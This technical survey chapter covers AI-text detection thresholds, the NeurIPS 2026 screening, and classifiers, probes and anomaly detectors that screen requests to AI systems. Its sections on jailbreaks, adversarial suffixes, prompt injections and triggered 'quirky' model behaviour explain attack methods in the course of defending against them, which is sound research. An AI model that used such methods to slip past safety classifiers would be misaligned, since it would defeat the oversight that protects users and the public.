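Conformal calibration uses a collection of human texts to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate. The operator runs the detector on n human texts and then gives each new text, with score s, a p-value:

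p-value = (1 + number of the n texts that score at least s) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the text if its p-value is at most α. With 999 human texts and α set at 1%, it flags a new text only if no more than nine of the 999 score as high or higher. If a person wrote the new text and it comes from the same population as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and being flagged.

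This method works with any detector score and needs no machine-generated texts. But with n human texts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 0.1% limit requires at least 999 of them. With exactly 999, the detector flags only texts that score above all of them.

The guarantee holds on average over all the collections an operator might have drawn. A single collection of 999 texts may happen to contain no very high scores, which makes the threshold too low. With a collection of this size, the true false-positive rate has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%, which is again 3/n.

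The guarantee also doesn't hold if new texts come from a different population, such as the web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. A larger benchmark sample would have made the rate more precise for benchmark texts, but no more accurate for web pages.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A single threshold can keep the average false positive rate (FPR) within a cap α even though the rate for a particular genre or group of writers exceeds it. An operator can instead set a separate threshold τ_g for each group g, so that FPR_g(τ_g) ≤ α for every group.

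Setting a separate threshold for each group of writers moves some of the inequality from false alarms to misses. If the second group's own writing scores one standard deviation higher on average than the first's, separate thresholds can bring both false-positive rates to 1%. But if machine texts average four standard deviations above the first group's human average, whoever submits them, the detector catches 95% of those submitted by the first group and 75% of those submitted by the second.

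The operator also has to know which group a text belongs to. A website's operator knows whether a post is a recipe or a review, but a university can't tell from an essay whether its author is a native speaker. Students who were asked might not answer truthfully if the answer affected their chance of being flagged.

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) set thresholds for several zero-shot detectors so that each flagged 1% of a sample of Kazakh human text. On new human passages, the detectors flagged between 0.6% and 1.4%, but they missed much of the machine text. One existing trained detector, TMR RoBERTa, flagged 81% of human passages and had an AUROC of 0.29. It tended to rate human text as more likely to be machine-generated than actual machine text, so no threshold could have made it useful.

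#### A limit for every section of a website

Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, argue that a website should keep its false-positive rate at 0.1% in every section, such as news, poetry and recipes. Their detector has a single threshold but adjusts the score to the section. It standardises unusual characters, computes a Binoculars score and combines this with the output of a small classifier for that section:

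score = (1 − κ) × Binoculars score + κ × classifier output

Both parts of the detector are on a common scale, and κ sets the classifier's influence. Cui and colleagues chose the κ that gave the highest recall while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 0.5% in each of five parts of the training data. On text from RAID's eight genres, including altered texts, the detector caught 55.5% of machine texts, while Binoculars with the same character clean-up caught 50.5%.

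Cui and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of a pooled sample of 3,000 human texts, but their test couldn't confirm that rate in each section. Most sections had 1,000 human test texts, and even with no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 0.3%. They therefore required an upper bound of at most 1% in every section, which allows up to four false alarms per 1,000 texts. NormDetect made four on Reddit posts. The evidence supports a limit of 1% per section, ten times the 0.1% target.

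This test is also harder to pass in a section with fewer texts. A fine-tuned DeBERTa model caught 83% of machine texts and made seven false alarms overall, one fewer than NormDetect. It failed because two of the seven were among only 521 reviews, which put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate for reviews at 1.2%. With two false alarms among 1,000 reviews, the bound would have been 0.63% and DeBERTa would have passed. A cautious website might still reject a detector that it can't show to be safe, but DeBERTa's failure is weak evidence that it wrongly flags reviews more often than other texts.

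The same shortage of data affects conformal thresholds. Cui and colleagues tested a detector that sets a separate threshold for each range of text lengths. At its default setting, most ranges had fewer than the required 999 human texts, so the detector could never flag a text in those ranges.

### The NeurIPS 2026 screening

The NeurIPS position-paper track combined several thresholds to make real decisions. Position papers argue for a view, and the 2026 rules allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor edits. The chairs ran Pangram 3.3.2 on 969 submissions.

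Pangram divided each paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flagged a window if its estimated probability of containing AI-generated text exceeded 0.75. A paper's score was the share of its windows flagged, so a paper could score 100% even if AI did not write every word. Of all submissions, 28.2% scored 100%, and 42.7% scored at least 90%.

As a control, the chairs used 159 papers from the 2022 edition of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. None scored 50% or more, so the true rate of such scores among papers like these is probably below 1.9%. If the same bound held for the NeurIPS submissions, at most about 18 papers without AI text would have scored 50% or more.

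#### Shrinking the windows

The chairs worried that a few AI-written sentences could be enough to flag a long window. They tried shorter windows on ten position papers that ChatGPT had generated:

| Window length | Average score | Papers scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | 62% | 0 of 10 |

They chose 100 words, which locates AI text more precisely but loses some recall. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, while the share scoring at least 50% fell only from 70.5% to 62.3%.

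Lower recall probably explains only part of the drop. If 70% of the high-scoring submissions had stayed above 90%, as the ChatGPT papers did, the share would have fallen only to about 30%. Many of the submissions may have mixed human and AI text, although ten test papers are too few to be sure.

In the chairs' test on passages from ten FAccT papers, Pangram did not flag permitted edits but did flag the uses of GPT-5.5 that clearly broke the rules. It never flagged a passage in which GPT-5.5 wrote only the last 20% or less.

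#### The decisions

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection without appeal | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Rejection without appeal | At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers with at least one above 80% | 79 |
| Rejection without appeal | At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 |
| Request for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

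This resulted in 178 rejections without appeal and 123 requests for evidence. The 12.7% of submissions that scored at least 90% also number 123, but they are a different group from the 123 papers in the last row. Only 77 of the high-scoring papers are in the first row, so the chairs probably counted the others under the second or third.

Authors who received a request had about two weeks, until 15 June, to show that they had followed the rules. The chairs asked for an online version history showing the paper before AI editing, just after the main AI edits, and as submitted. They also asked for an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. They said they might consider equivalent evidence.

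A lower threshold for requesting old drafts fits the cost rule, because having to find them harms an honest author less than losing the paper would.

The chairs said they acted partly because AI-generated prose can read smoothly and still depart from what its authors meant, which leaves reviewers to do the checking. It also makes credit for the ideas unclear. Some authors may verify every line, but readers can't tell from the finished paper. The chairs thought too many submissions appeared to break the rules for them to rely on authors' declarations.

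#### Objections

Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes a debate that began with a rejected author's complaint on Reddit. Critics questioned the false-positive rate, the use of a closed-source detector and what they saw as circular reasoning.

The third rejection rule is the most clearly circular. It treats an author's declaration of no AI use as false because of the Pangram score, then uses that supposed falsehood to justify acting on a lower score. An author who truthfully declared no AI use, but whose paper Pangram wrongly scored at 50%, had the paper rejected with no appeal. A denial should raise the odds of a violation only if people who break the rules are more likely to deny AI use than people who follow them, and nearly all authors who used no AI will say so.

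The chairs could justify a lower threshold by arguing that a false declaration is itself an offence, which makes a miss more serious. But that wouldn't explain why authors who scored 50% had no appeal when others who scored 85% could submit evidence.

The rule about an author's other rejected papers has a similar weakness, because one person's style may trigger Pangram in every paper.

Validation is the other main problem. The chairs based their decisions on 100-word windows, which they had checked on human writing from only ten papers. The control on 159 papers used the long windows. Isley and colleagues had a better control, essays from the same programme written before ChatGPT. Still, a human paper would be at risk of rejection only if at least half its windows, and in most cases at least 80%, were false alarms. That is very unlikely if the errors are independent, but less unlikely if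 they come from an author's style.

The hardest cases are probably papers whose authors had a model reword their own drafts, since the rules didn't clearly forbid this and Pangram often flags it. The chairs acknowledged that it is often impossible to tell careful users of AI from people who broke the rules, and argued that authors should have to prove they followed them.

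## Classifiers that screen requests to AI systems

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users can often get past that training. Some companies therefore also run separate classifiers on users' requests and the models' answers. An AI service has to decide about a request within seconds, with little information beyond the conversation, and nearly all the requests it receives are harmless.

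### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. The most thoroughly tested version covers only chemical weapons. Its rules forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals, for example. The list of allowed content is much longer and includes everyday chemistry, such as how soap is made, and unrelated tasks, such as making a sandwich. It also includes harmful requests that don't involve chemistry, such as how to create a fake ID, which other safeguards have to handle.

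Anthropic turns the rules into a working system as follows:

1. A language model that has no training in refusing requests writes examples for every category, both allowed and forbidden, along with replies to them.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in styles that people use to get around safeguards.
3. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless requests and replies, which it collects from contractors and not from its users.
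4. It fine-tunes one language model to classify requests and another to classify replies.
5. It sets a threshold for each classifier using ordinary conversations.

If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real ones. But the classifier learns from model-generated requests, which may differ from what people ask.

The reply classifier has to work before the reply is complete, because users see each word as the model produces it. After each token t, it estimates the probability p_t that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful. Its training loss is

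loss = λ × L_next + Σ_t CE(y, p_t)

where y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and CE is the cross-entropy loss used to train text detectors. L_next is the loss for predicting the next token, which helps to prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight. As training proceeds, Anthropic gradually replaces p_t with the highest estimate so far, since the system can't take back a decision to stop a reply. In a test with 10,000 replies to attacks (attempts to get harmful answers past the safeguards), the system stopped too late in about 1.2% of cases.

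### What the harmless examples are for

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits on false alarms. The system could flag at most 5% of single-message conversations in WildChat. It could also add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. This is the same method as capping a text detector's false-positive rate.

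When the false positive rate is capped, a classifier that scores harmless requests more accurately can catch more harmful ones. Suppose a classifier gives many school chemistry questions a score of 0.9. To stay under the cap, its threshold has to be above 0.9, so it misses every harmful request that scores lower. If it learns to give those questions low scores, the threshold can come down. Sharma and colleagues found that adding the synthetic harmless examples improved attack detection by over 40%, even though both versions of the classifier had the same pool of ordinary text. Leaving out any one of the three kinds of allowed content made the results worse.

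Anthropic could also reduce false alarms by checking which harmless topics the classifier blocked, adding them to the rules and retraining. This resembles Pangram's search for hard negatives. But Anthropic left out some supposedly harmless examples because they were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the training labels unreliable.

The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it unusable. Better training and new thresholds cut this to about 1.7% under the same broad rules, which covered several kinds of weapon. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the chemical-weapons version refused about 19 more than the model alone, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It raised the share of test attacks blocked from 14% to 95% and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

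### Reading the request and the reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's next system, which appeared in January 2026. The reply classifier in the 2025 system did not receive the request, so it could misjudge a reply whose meaning depended on the request. The new system uses an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then each new part of the reply together with the request.

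Anthropic compared the exchange classifier with its own rebuilt version of the older pair of classifiers, setting both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The pair refused 0.073% of live traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, so access to the context may prevent some false alarms. But the two systems guarded different Claude models, which could explain part of the gap. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to process every reply.

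### The probe

To reduce computation, Anthropic added a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations instead of its text. The model already computes these activations as it writes, so using them takes almost no extra computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

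At each token t, the probe multiplies the activations a_t from all the model's layers by learned weights c and adds a constant b:

z_t = c · a_t + b

The result is called a logit. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts it into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a negative logit means the request is probably harmless.

During training, the probe uses the average logit over the last 16 tokens:

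z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Averaging reduces false alarms from single words. Suppose the name of a poison in a history essay has a logit of 8, and the 15 tokens before it each have −4. On its own, the name would have a probability of 0.9997 and would stop the reply. The average is −3.25, a probability of only about 0.04. A truly harmful passage should keep the logit high for many tokens in a row. (In use, the probe replaces this average with a running one that requires storing only one number.)

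The training loss also gives the most suspicious positions the most weight:

loss = Σ_t w_t × CE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t / T) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / T)

The weights add up to 1, and the temperature T controls how strongly they favour high logits. Anthropic set T to 1.

If a harmless reply has 100 positions, and z̄ is −4 at 99 of them and 2 at the other, the plain average of the losses is 0.04, so training would barely correct the one false alarm. The weighted loss is 1.71, because the position with the false alarm gets 80% of the weight. This weighting suits a system in which one false alarm at any point stops the whole reply.

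The weighting also helps with replies that begin innocently and become harmful later. An unweighted loss penalises the probe for rating the innocent opening of such a reply as harmless. If half of the replies with that opening later became harmful, the probe would learn to give the opening a 0.5 probability of being harmful. The weighted loss gives little weight to positions with low logits, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and still flag what follows.

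Anthropic compared versions of the probe at the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, so a better version was one that missed fewer attacks. Averaging and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. The finished probe did nearly as well on recorded attacks as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### The cascade

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the fine-tuned Haiku classifier. The decision on those combines both logits:

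z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A false alarm from the probe uses some computing time but doesn't block anyone unless the combined score is also high. The probe's threshold can therefore be low enough to catch nearly everything suspicious. The combined score works better than either score alone, partly because their errors tend to differ.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The table compares the designs, with the older pair's compute use set to 100.

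| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Compute use fell by a factor of about 40 compared with the single exchange classifier. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier would by itself cut compute use about 18-fold, if escalated exchanges are of average length. A more efficient classifier probably explains most of the rest of the reduction.

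The fall in refusals from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% is less informative because the two figures come from different Claude models, rules and samples of traffic. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073%, which suggests that the new design cut refusals by about a third, rather than by the nearly 90% that the original figures imply. The cascade without a probe had an even lower refusal rate than the final system. The probe mainly reduced computation and made the system more resistant to attack. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the final system, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all the target questions.

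### Specialist questions

Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers on chemistry questions from two benchmarks. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 26% of the graduate-level questions from GPQA. They also blocked 3.4% of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused.

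As with text detectors, errors like these barely change the overall false-positive rate. If one conversation in 1,000 were about graduate-level chemistry, a 26% false-positive rate on those conversations would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, but a research chemist would still have about one question in four blocked.

A classifier needs some knowledge of chemistry to tell an advanced but harmless question from a dangerous one, and a small classifier may lack it. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of five sizes, each set to catch 20% of attacks. The larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless questions in both benchmarks. A working system would flag requests much more readily, so the comparison doesn't show how much size would reduce false alarms at a threshold that catches most attacks.

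Specialist questions were still a problem for classifiers in 2026. In August, Anthropic changed the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to reduce false positives. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this cut blocks by about 85%, though the safeguards still barred areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Part of that fall could simply come from a higher threshold for blocking.

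### Longer conversations

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied how well probes transfer to new kinds of input. They built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid in this area because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

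They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and short conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. They also chose thresholds on different kinds of data from the test data, as an operator usually has to. Each threshold minimised a weighted error on the validation data:

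weighted error = Σ w_i × error_i / Σ w_i

The weights were 50 for the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for the rate of missed attacks and 2 for the rate of false alarms on harmless security questions. Because these weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, one missed attack can count more than one false alarm on an ordinary request, despite its lower weight. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the missed attack would count about 1,000 times as much.

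The table shows some of the results on test data. The ordinary requests are about coding.

| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Security questions flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
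| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.3% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Highest 10-token average | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

An attention probe learns which tokens matter and takes a weighted average of their scores. It missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones, because its weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt. If each of 50 harmful tokens gets 400 times as much weight as an ordinary token, together they have about 95% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only about 2% in a 900,000-token prompt, where the harmless text almost entirely determines the average.

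Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, which have more chances to contain a misleading token. If each token independently had a one in 10 million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance for the whole prompt would be 0.01% at 1,000 tokens and about 9% at 900,000. One probe of this type flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts.

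Kramár and colleagues got a better balance by taking a weighted average over every run of 10 tokens and using the highest one:

score = max over t of (Σ α_j × v_j / Σ α_j), for j from t − 9 to t

where v_j is a token's score and α_j its weight. A short attack can then dominate its own window however long the prompt is, while a single odd token has less effect. Anthropic's averaging over 16 tokens works in much the same way. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much.

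The probe with 10-token windows still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, although its training data included conversations of that kind. Every classifier in the table also flagged a far higher share of harmless security questions than of ordinary requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the security questions and 0.3% of the ordinary requests, so a general-purpose model's wider knowledge evidently doesn't stop it from wrongly flagging specialists' questions.

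Google's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's in that it relies on the probe alone when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a larger model. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. These experiments informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

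### Datasets left out of training

Developers often test a malicious-prompt classifier on examples from the same datasets they trained it on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared this with testing on a dataset left out of training entirely. It used 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts were direct requests for harmful content. Others were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, such as an email or web page, to make it act against its user's wishes.

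Fomin trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the AUROC was 0.996. When they came from a dataset left out of training, it was 0.912. The gap was between 8 and 16.5 points across four models. Part of it may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, whose scales can differ, but accuracy on individual datasets fell too:

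| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

The Enron dataset consists of ordinary business emails. When these emails were left out of the classifier's training data, its false-positive rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. An operator who relied on the usual test, with Enron emails in the training data, would have expected about one false alarm in 125 emails and got more than one in six. The rate probably rose because the other datasets include emails with attacks hidden in them, so without the Enron emails the classifier had fewer examples from which to learn that most emails are harmless.

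Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Fomin found that a simple classifier could name the right dataset 96.6% of the time. But this can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, which also occurred on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap, changing the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. One removed the activation patterns that best identified the dataset, but this made detection worse, apparently because those patterns overlap with the ones that indicate an attack. Pu and colleagues had some success with a related idea for text detectors, where a generator's quirks may be easier to separate from the general signs of machine writing.

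Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found a similar drop with classifiers that read text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 694 prompts and averaged the results over three training runs. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 96% of attacks from familiar datasets and 58% from a mix of two new ones. The familiar test set had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 5% rate means two false alarms, and the 96% is approximate. They set the thresholds using each test set's own harmless prompts, as in MELD's comparisons with other detectors, so an operator's false-positive rate could differ.

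Akinrele and Gowda's hardest test used harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore" and "system". A simple word-frequency classifier caught 54% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. When they added features that flag typical attack phrases, recall rose slightly on familiar data, from 62% to 64%, but fell to 5% on the hard test because the harmless prompts set off the same flags. LLM Guard, a ready-made tool, caught only 0.3% of attacks on this test, but it did better than the classifiers they compared it with on a more conventional set of prompt injections.

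General-purpose models used as judges have a different weakness: they are sensitive to how their instructions are worded. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four versions of a prompt asking it to spot attacks. Across the four versions, the model caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, and its false-positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. The version that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

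## Flagging unusual requests and automated accounts by their departure from normal use

Anomaly detection can catch kinds of misuse that nobody has listed because, unlike a trained request classifier, it needs no examples of harmful requests. An operator collects normal traffic, fits a statistical model to it, measures how far each new item lies from that model, and flags the most distant ones. An item can be a single request, one user's behaviour or the activity of a group of accounts.

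### Unusual and harmful are different properties

Most false alarms in anomaly detection come from harmless items that happen to be rare. If P(x | normal) is the probability of seeing a request x in normal traffic, a simple anomaly score is

score = −ln P(x | normal)

A classifier that has learned from both kinds of request estimates a ratio instead:

P(x | harmful) / P(x | normal)

A request in Welsh for a knitting pattern gets a high anomaly score because such requests are rare in normal traffic. But they are probably at least as rare among harmful requests, so their rarity is no reason for suspicion. The anomaly score leaves out how common a request is among harmful requests, so it can't be used to distinguish this request from a dangerous one that is equally rare in normal traffic. A harmful request in plain English may resemble thousands of harmless ones and get a low score.

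An operator can decide how many items to flag, but has little control over what kind of items they are. If 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, as in the earlier example, flagging the most unusual 0.1% would flag 10,000 requests, so precision would be at most 1%.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity is the simplest measure of how unusual a request is. Request filters flag high perplexity, while AI-text detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. Researchers proposed these filters in 2023 to stop adversarial suffixes, which are strings found by automated search that can make a model comply with a harmful request. The early suffixes looked like gibberish.

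In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 attack prompts with machine-generated suffixes, 79 attack prompts written by people, and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the machine-generated attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks, particularly short phrases and prompts containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

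Short prompts score high on average surprise because they have few easily predicted tokens. In a longer message, the earlier tokens provide context that usually makes the later ones easier to predict, which lowers the average.

The attacks were long, since each added a suffix to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on two features, perplexity and length in tokens. They compared it with a plain perplexity threshold using the F2 score, which gives recall more weight than precision:

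F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The best plain threshold, about 1,000, scored 87.2%, and the two-feature classifier scored 94.2%. Based on the published scores, a stricter threshold of 400 must have flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts, while the two-feature classifier flagged only one or two of about 26,000. Most of those prompts came from research datasets, so the rate on real traffic could be quite different.

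The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test but none of the 23 that people had written. The human-written attacks were in ordinary, readable English, so neither their perplexity nor their length distinguished them from normal requests.

Averaging perplexity over a long, mostly normal prompt can also hide a short strange passage. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore tested a filter that computes perplexity separately for each stretch of text. This filter was harder to evade with attacks designed to have low perplexity, but the study still called perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed". Alon and Kamfonas report that the study's filters rejected roughly 7% of harmless prompts on average.

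Later tests showed the same weaknesses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics could also cause many false alarms, according to the paper.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change instead of a high average. Their detector measures the model's uncertainty at each token and compares it with the level in the operator's own fixed instructions. It then keeps a running total called a CUSUM, which in its standard form is

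S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

where z_t is the standardised uncertainty at token t and k is a small allowance. The detector flags the prompt if S passes a threshold.

Suppose k is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. A single odd word with z = 3 raises S from 0 to 2.5, and if the next five tokens are average (z = 0), S falls back to 0. If S starts at 0 and z stays at 1, S grows by 0.5 per token and reaches 4 after eight tokens. One misspelling therefore doesn't trigger an alarm, but a long run of code or an unfamiliar language could still cause a false one, because the uncertainty may stay high throughout.

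### Distance from normal activations

A prompt can be fluent and still differ from normal traffic in its meaning or in how the model processes it. To measure this, a detector can use an embedding of the prompt or the model's activations, both of which are lists of numbers. The standard measure of distance is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the list of numbers for the new prompt, μ is the average for normal prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together.

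Consider an invented example with only two numbers, the length of a prompt and its count of technical terms. Both are on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and their correlation in normal traffic is 0.8, so longer prompts tend to be more technical. The formula then becomes

D² = (x₁² − 1.6 × x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36

| Prompt | Length | Technical terms | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
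|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 2.83 | 6.32 |

Prompts A and B are the same straight-line distance from the average, but B breaks the usual pattern because it is long and untechnical. If normal prompts follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of them. The detector would flag B and pass A, even if B is someone's account of a bad week and A is a detailed request for help with a weapon.

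Real activations contain thousands of numbers per layer, so estimating Σ well takes a lot of normal data. The estimate also describes only the traffic the operator collected, and requests from a new group of legitimate users can differ greatly from that traffic.

#### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a model's internal activity to look for answers that the model produced in an abnormal way, even if the prompt and answer both look ordinary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested it on models trained to answer in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly if a prompt contained one of 16 names similar to "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 names similar to "Bob".

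Johnston and colleagues trained detectors to recognise what was normal from easy questions with Alice-type names, then tested them on harder questions with names the detectors had not seen. Half of the task was to ignore these harmless changes. Detectors using the Mahalanobis distance between activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages over all the kinds of detector they tried, on some of the tasks.

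| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic, but on some other tasks it was no better than guessing. On a few tasks this was because Llama had barely learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. That doesn't explain the poor detection on city populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the rule.

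Using a different detector rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those for two other activation-based methods, so all three mostly succeeded and failed in the same cases. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that the technique might be useful only where mistakes matter little.

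Even the good results don't show that the false-positive rate is low. AUROC here measures how well the detector separates hard questions of one type from hard questions of the other. If an operator set the threshold using the easy questions, the detector might flag many hard questions that the model had answered normally, because they were hard.

### Recognising AI agents on websites

Anomaly detection can also be used to identify whether a person or an AI agent is acting. An agent that shops or fills in forms for a person works through a browser, and a website can record its typing, scrolling and mouse events. Once researchers have recordings of both agents and people, they can train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart.

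For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and recorded seven agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Three of the agents typed with keystrokes averaging 1 to 10 milliseconds apart. Others pasted text or filled in a field without keystrokes. The agents' cursors also jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students moved the mouse along a continuous path. The students' typing and scrolling also varied much more.

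A classifier that used 50 features of this behaviour identified the seven agents and the people almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.999. But when Wang and colleagues left one of the three tasks out of training and tested the classifier on it, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Sometimes the classifier mistook one agent for another, which wouldn't matter to a site operator who only wants to know whether a person is present. Because F1 includes these errors, it doesn't measure how often the classifier mistook people for agents.

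Adding details of the browser and computer, such as screen size and fonts, raised F1 on the unfamiliar tasks to at least 0.93. This result may overstate how well the method generalises, because the students used their own computers while the agents ran on a few test machines or their companies' servers. The classifier could partly have learned to recognise the machines. An agent running on a customer's home laptop may have the same browser details as the customer.

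*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six agents with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. The timing of page requests identified people poorly, with an F1 of 0.54, but behaviour on the page identified every person and agent without error. Because the study included only 30 people, the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 10%. Several agents moved the mouse between clicks, so checking for an absence of mouse movement would miss some agents.

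#### What the classifier has learned to recognise

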